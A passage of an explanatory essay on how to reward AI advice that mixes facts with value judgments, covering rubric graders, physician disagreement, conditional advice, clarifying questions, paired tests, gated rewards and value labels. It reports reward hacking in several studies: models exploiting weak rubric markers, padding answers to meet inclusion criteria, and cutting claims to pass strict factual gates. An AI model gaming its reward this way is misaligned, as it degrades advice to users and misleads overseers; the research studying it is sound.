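Training made the problem much worse when the marker was weak. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak marker, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. The strong marker greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it, as the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

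In 36% of about 53,000 mistakes, the marker gave credit for an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In another 35%, it credited something the answer had implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. The two markers made these kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

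Accurate marking wasn't enough either. In the medical run with the strong marker, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same three model families without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher on completeness but lower on factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10) and conciseness (2.91).

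Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics may be the cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% rewarded them for avoiding something, such as a false statement. A model can meet the first kind of criterion by writing more. The researchers say their evidence is only correlational, and they trained each version once.

The study had no category for criteria that join a fact to a judgment about what matters, so it did not measure how markers handle them. It is still relevant to advice because the markers' most common mistake was to credit an answer that met only one of two required parts, and a designer who puts a mixed statement into a rubric will often write a criterion with several parts, such as "states the bleeding risk and correctly judges whether this patient should accept it". It is reasonable to worry that markers would accept the right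 figure with the wrong judgment as readily as other incomplete answers, but the study did not test this.

### Physicians as judges

If checkers shouldn't handle verdicts, people with the right expertise could set the standard for the judge, but such people don't always agree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a given criterion. Exactly two physicians judged the answer in most cases, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

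The physicians agreed in the other 77.5%, but chance could account for much of that. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who did that at random would agree about 65% of the time. Adjusting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, below the figures of about 0.5 for the RAND panels' ratings of inappropriate surgery, though the tasks differ. HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians and the same range between physicians and a model. A model judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other has therefore learned all it can from their marks.

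The data give little evidence that the physicians disagreed because some held stricter values than others. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Criteria with more evaluative wording did produce more disagreement, but the wording and length of the criterion and the length of the answer together explained only about 1% of it. These figures don't rule out differences in values, since a physician could be cautious about bleeding and relaxed about sedatives without being stricter overall. That kind of difference, along with inconsistency, falls within the 82% of the variation that the analysis can't explain.

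Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context that someone could have supplied. They disagreed on about 13% of the other cases, whether or not medicine had a settled answer. This fits the idea that a verdict depends on the person, because physicians who don't know a patient's circumstances have to guess them and may guess differently. But the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the disagreement, so supplying the context would probably leave most of it in place.

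Borgohain and Mariathas also asked three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to classify each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (dependent on a judgment of what is good). By majority vote, about 70% were normative, but the individual models' shares ranged from 71% for Gemini to 91% for Claude. The models agreed on individual criteria with a kappa of only 0.43. A hybrid reward that used one of these models to route criteria would therefore send some to the checker that another model would have sent to the judge.

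## Ways to reward advice that mixes fact and judgment

If models can't agree on which criteria are factual, designers have reason to prefer rewards that depend less on that distinction. Researchers have trained models to ask clarifying questions, to answer matched prompts alike, and to answer from a stated perspective. They have also rewarded one part of an answer only if another part is right. But they have rarely used these methods on advice like "this treatment is appropriate". Conditional recommendations, labels for a model's values, and richer descriptions of what people care about have been proposed but not yet used in training.

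### Putting the value in an "if"

An adviser who doesn't know how a client would react to a loss can say, "If a 30% loss would force you to sell, 60% in stocks is too much." A checker can test this conditional advice by accepting the "if" and working out whether a portfolio with 60% in stocks could lose 30%. It would if stocks halved and the client's other savings kept their value. American shares fell by more than half between 2007 and 2009, so a loss of that size is possible.

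The checker no longer has to apply its own threshold to the client's tolerance for losses. But one condition may not be enough. Some clients would accept a small chance of a forced sale for higher returns, so "too much" also depends on how likely stocks are to halve. The adviser can add "and you want less than a one in twenty chance of that in ten years", but each extra condition makes the advice harder to use.

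Training could also turn conditionals into empty hedging. "If you're comfortable with the risk, this fund could suit you" is true of every fund, so a checker would pass it. One safeguard is to ask whether different figures would make the sentence false. If stocks never fell by more than a third, a portfolio with 60% in stocks would lose at most 20% from them, and the earlier conditional about stocks would be false. The hedge would be true whatever the figures, so it should earn no reward. The reward should also require a verdict once the user has settled the condition. If a patient has said that a bleed is three times as bad as a stroke, the adviser should say "then I wouldn't take it" instead of giving a formula.

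Conditional advice can't be fully checked when its condition contains a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates. Take "If you don't want to be a burden on your children, buy care insurance." A checker could compare the cost of care with the children's income, but those figures wouldn't show whether weekly visits would make the parent a burden, because that depends on what the family think they owe each other.

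The closest thing to a test is one of Basu's prompts for GPT-5.2, which asked the model to describe how its recommendation would change if the patient held the opposite values. With this prompt, the model's treatment scores shifted by a further quarter of a point on average on the 1-to-5 scale, but the number that moved in the expected direction did not increase. The test used only one patient description, and a prompt is a much weaker intervention than training.

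### Asking before answering

A model can also ask the user for the missing value. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the idea that a question is worth as much as the improvement its answer makes possible. Suppose 70% of patients think a bleed is as bad as a stroke and 30% think it is three times as bad. The drug that prevents 20 strokes and causes 8 bleeds has a net benefit of 12 strokes per 1,000 patients for the first group and −4 for the second. Recommending it to everyone yields

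0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × (−4) = 7.2.

Asking the question and recommending the drug only to patients it suits yields 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so the question is worth 1.2 strokes per 1,000 patients, minus the nuisance of answering it. If the drug caused only 4 bleeds, it would suit everyone and the question would be worth nothing. This calculation can undervalue a question that is useful mainly because it leads to a better second question.

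Training on this principle is hard because, as *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) points out, a single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which question helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead rewards each question separately. The model in training talks to a simulated user who knows what they want. A second model, kept fixed during training, estimates how likely the correct response is with and without the user's reply, and the question earns a reward for the increase.

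That method needs a correct response for every prompt. For advice, the designer would have to give each simulated user a set of values and work out which recommendation suits them. This is easy when the user is weighing the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed, and much harder when they are deciding whether to leave their job. The simulated user's values are also fixed, so leading questions can't shift them during training and the reward doesn't discourage such questions.

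A policy can ask more questions without asking useful ones. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the task was to work out which object a user meant. One policy asked many questions but got 78.2% of cases right, compared with 79.2% for a policy that never asked, and the penalty for asking cut its reward from 0.584 to 0.486. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. Another policy asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and received a reward of 0.938.

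### Moving only when it should

Paired tests compare a model's answers to prompts that differ in one respect. The tester changes the facts while holding the user's values fixed, then does the reverse, and rewards advice that changes only when it should. Ross and Lo's check of which client characteristics influence a portfolio is similar, but it doesn't specify when the portfolio should change.

The question about the drug that prevents 20 strokes per 1,000 patients has four versions. The drug causes either 4 or 8 bleeds, and the patient thinks a bleed is either as bad as a stroke or three times as bad.

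| Bleeds | Times as bad as a stroke | Harm, in strokes | Right verdict | Credit if the model always says "take it" | Credit if the model declines for every patient with a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | Take it | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | Take it | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | Take it | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | Decline | 0 | 0.5 |

Each prompt belongs to two pairs, one in which only the number of bleeds changes and one in which only the ratio changes. The verdict should change in the two pairs that include the last prompt and stay the same in the other two. An answer's credit is the share of its pairs in which the verdict correctly changes or stays the same. Both flawed models average 0.5, and each model's wrong verdict gets zero, so the training signal is strongest where the advice is wrong.

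The prompt states how bad a bleed is, so no judge has to decide. The credit also depends on the facts and the values together, which isn't possible with a sum of separate scores for facts and verdicts. But a model that got every verdict backwards would earn full credit, because its advice would change in exactly the right pairs. The test must therefore also check the direction of each change. More bleeds, or a greater fear of them, may turn "take it" into "decline" but never the reverse. This rule still works when a patient says only that bleeds frighten them and nobody can calculate which pairs should differ.

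*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on 50 clinical dilemmas without training them. Rewording the sentences that carried the values changed the models' recommendations less than 9% of the time on average, even when every word in those sentences was different. Recommendations changed 3% of the time when the original was repeated and 23% of the time when the values were reversed, so the models responded more to the substance than to the wording. It is unclear whether 23% is enough, because some recommendations should stay the same when the values are reversed and the dilemmas have no right answers.

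Training has covered only half of the idea, the pairs of prompts that should get the same answer. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs that differed only in a person's race or gender. Ordinary reinforcement learning made answers more helpful but also widened the differences between them within each pair. This was partly because the reward model tended to score an identical answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person.

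The best method that Demir and colleagues tested took the answers to both prompts, swapped words such as "she" and "he", and scored them under the same prompt, so that any remaining gap came from the answers. It then penalised the gap in average score. All the methods slowed the growth of bias, but none returned the model to where it had started. Someone also had to label which pairs should get the same answer, and Demir and colleagues concede that these labels encode "contestable normative claims". For the drug, the labels can be calculated from the ratio the patient gave, but for most advice the labeller's own values would influence them.

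*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a variant that trains the reward model. A language model rewrites an answer to worsen one important quality while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model learns to score the rewrite lower. A designer could use the same technique to train a judge to detect when a verdict no longer fits the figures in the answer.

### No credit for a verdict built on a wrong fact

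A weighted sum penalises a wrong bleeding rate no more than a wrong approval date. A gate fixes this by multiplying the credit for one part of an answer by a number that depends on whether another part is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, gives a version for question answering:

reward = c + c / (1 + e^(−c)) × (other terms).

Here c is the answer's correctness, from 0 to 1, and the other terms cover qualities such as the use of evidence. Those terms contribute nothing when c is 0, 31% of their value when c is 0.5, and 73% when c is 1.

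For advice, c should measure only the facts that the verdict depends on. Suppose an answer recommends the drug, correctly states 20 strokes but gives 4 bleeds instead of 8, and gets 0.7 from a judge. One of the two figures is right, so c is 0.5, and with equal weights the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. A gate on the bleeding rate removes the judge's share and leaves 0.25, while a wrong approval date would leave the gate open. Somebody still has to specify which facts matter. The gate must also close when the figure is missing, or the model will learn to leave it out. Gating doesn't help when the figures are right but the verdict is wrong for this patient, because the gate stays open.

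*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a related idea in training. When a small model was rewarded with a weighted sum of criteria, its score on the kind of criteria it was trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which measured whether it got the decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. The incentive was visible before training, since deleting the key recommendation from an answer lowered its score by 0.9 points, while naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3.

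The researchers then sorted the criteria into a few groups. A group counted only if the answer met all its criteria and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the physicians' score to 36.8. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them reached 34.9, whereas capping the length of answers reached only 27.1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had attributed a similar decline to incomplete rubrics, but these results suggest that adding the scores was much of the cause. Even with grouping, the model scored well below the untrained model's 54.1, whereas a model that learned by imitating sample answers from the same dataset, without any reward, reached 66.3. A language model did all the scoring.

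A gate can also be too strict. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a factual score that is 1 if the evidence supports every claim in an answer and 0 otherwise. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, an answer with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time, so the easiest way to raise the score is to make fewer claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*From Refuse to Richness*, 2026) saw this effect when they trained two small models on such a score alone. In one model, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 51%, but the average number of claims fell from 19 to 9 and the score for covering what the question needed fell from 0.36 to 0.16. Training on the sum of scores for support, coverage and a judge's preference gave a better balance.

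One result counts against sums and the other against gates, but the experiments differed in scope. The gate in Wang and colleagues' experiment covered every sentence, while each group in the fever experiment covered a few related criteria. Strictness doesn't explain why the groups worked, since partial credit within each group did about as well (36.3), as did a judge who scored the whole checklist at once (36.7). A gate on the one or two figures behind a verdict looks like a sensible compromise, though neither experiment tested it.

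### A judge told which values to apply

The simplest alternative is to leave the sentence whole, and the success of scoring all the items in a checklist together supports this. The judge gets the question, the answer, the correct facts and a statement of the values to apply, then gives the recommendation a single score. Because the same judge sees all of this, the score for "appropriate" can depend on both the bleeding rate and the patient's fear of bleeding.

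The judge has to be able to follow the values it is given. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether reward models can. For models that write answers, *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that steering was uneven across values, and that a strong value tended to dominate when the researchers combined several. Training may help, since *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found reinforcement learning particularly effective for making a model answer from a specified perspective. However, adopting a perspective is easier to score than giving good advice.

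Deciding whose values the judge should apply is harder. If the patient has stated theirs, those are the obvious choice. Otherwise, the designer has to pick a default. Wachter (2026), in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, observes that patients, clinicians, health systems and insurers often want different things. Physicians also disagree among themselves. Chandak and colleagues put their 50 dilemmas to 25 American physicians, and in 24 of them neither option got more than 70% of the votes.

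A single model doesn't reproduce that spread. When asked the same question ten times, each of the 12 models in the study usually gave the same recommendation nine or ten times. The researchers also estimated how much weight each model's choices gave to four principles of medical ethics, including respect for the patient's wishes. The physicians' pooled choices gave the patient's wishes a weight of 44%. Eight models fell within the range of individual physicians, but four outliers, including GPT-5.2, gave the patient's wishes only 6 to 13%. The panel was a convenience sample, so 44% shouldn't be treated as the correct weight. But a developer who uses one of these models as a judge without telling it which values to apply is still choosing how much each principle counts.

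Everyday advice has a similar default. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o labeled the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the 2,288 labels into four categories: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash then each chose an option in every dilemma.

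The researchers calculated how often each value won against each of the other three, then averaged the results. Benevolence and connection won least often in all three models. Exploration and growth beat it in all four forums, though for one model the gap on the men's forum could have been due to chance. Security won more often on the women's forum than on the careers forum. Reversing the order of the options left 92.5% of choices unchanged.

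The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show that the models favour growth more than people do. It also acknowledges that most options serve more than one value and that real advice isn't a forced choice. The three models are old. Still, if a judge had the same leaning and no other instructions, it would train a new model to recommend moving to the city slightly more often than people's circumstances justify, and fact-checking would not catch this.

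### Labels for a model's values

If a default is unavoidable, developers can at least disclose it. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 *NEJM AI* paper led by Isaac Kohane, proposes labels called "Values In the Model". According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, the labels are meant to reveal the priorities built into AI tools for health care. A label might show that a tool leans towards aggressive treatment, puts preventing harm above the patient's wishes, or aims to save money. The information would come partly from developers and partly from testing the tool on a large library of cases in which values conflict.

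One such case is a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia who refuses food supplements. When clinicians were asked whether to feed her by tube against her will, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. Fourteen language models were also split. A label could show doctors which side a tool takes, which they could not learn from its accuracy.

Labels rate the finished model rather than its answers in training, so they address hidden thresholds by warning people about them. They are also hard to fill in. Early data from Basu's pilot suggest that one label per model is too few, since GPT-5.2's default treatment score was 4 out of 5 for the heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient. When physicians independently relabelled which values each option in Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas served, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top priority, though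 the order of models by distance from the physicians was more stable. Once the test cases are public, they may end up in the training data of later models, so the library of cases must be replaced regularly.

A reward could also encourage a model to disclose its leaning within each answer. Basu tested this kind of disclosure with a prompt that asked GPT-5.2 to state its default orientation before and after reading the patient's preferences. With the prompt, its recommendation moved in the expected direction for five of eight statements instead of four, a difference that chance could easily produce.

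### Richer descriptions of what people value

All these remedies assume that someone can write down a person's values, as a ratio, a condition or a sentence in a prompt. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ways of doing this lose too much. A ranking of preferences can't distinguish a conviction from an impulse, an addiction or social pressure, and it leaves out the reasons behind a choice. Tan Zhi-Xuan had made a similar case in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Plain text, such as an instruction to be fair, can express more but leaves unclear what a value is or how to apply it to a new case.

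They propose "thick models of value", named after the thick concepts of philosophy. These would be structured descriptions that separate lasting values from passing wants, represent shared norms and include the reasons that connect one value to another. In their example, an assistant learns that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. A judge with a description like this might know that a client is cautious because she supports her parents, and so would recognise when that reason no longer applied. The description might also record what this family means by "a burden", which the conditional form couldn't.

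The obvious objection is that such a model only moves the judgment about what matters, because someone still has to decide what counts as a lasting value and what counts as an addiction. Edelman and colleagues raise the same objection to repairing preference rankings by excluding choices made under bad conditions, because economists have to bring in a view of which conditions are bad. But they also reply that even a questionnaire about preferences depends on a theory of which questions matter, since one could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, and that it is better to state that theory openly.

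That reply seems right but incomplete. A client can dispute a written claim that her caution comes from supporting her parents, but not a threshold she has never seen. Showing her the theory doesn't settle who should write it, though, and a detailed description of someone's reasons gives an adviser more chances to get them wrong. In comparing the approaches, Edelman and colleagues list "still mostly theoretical" among the problems with their own. It isn't yet clear whether a judge with a thick model of the client would score advice better than one who had only read what the client wrote.
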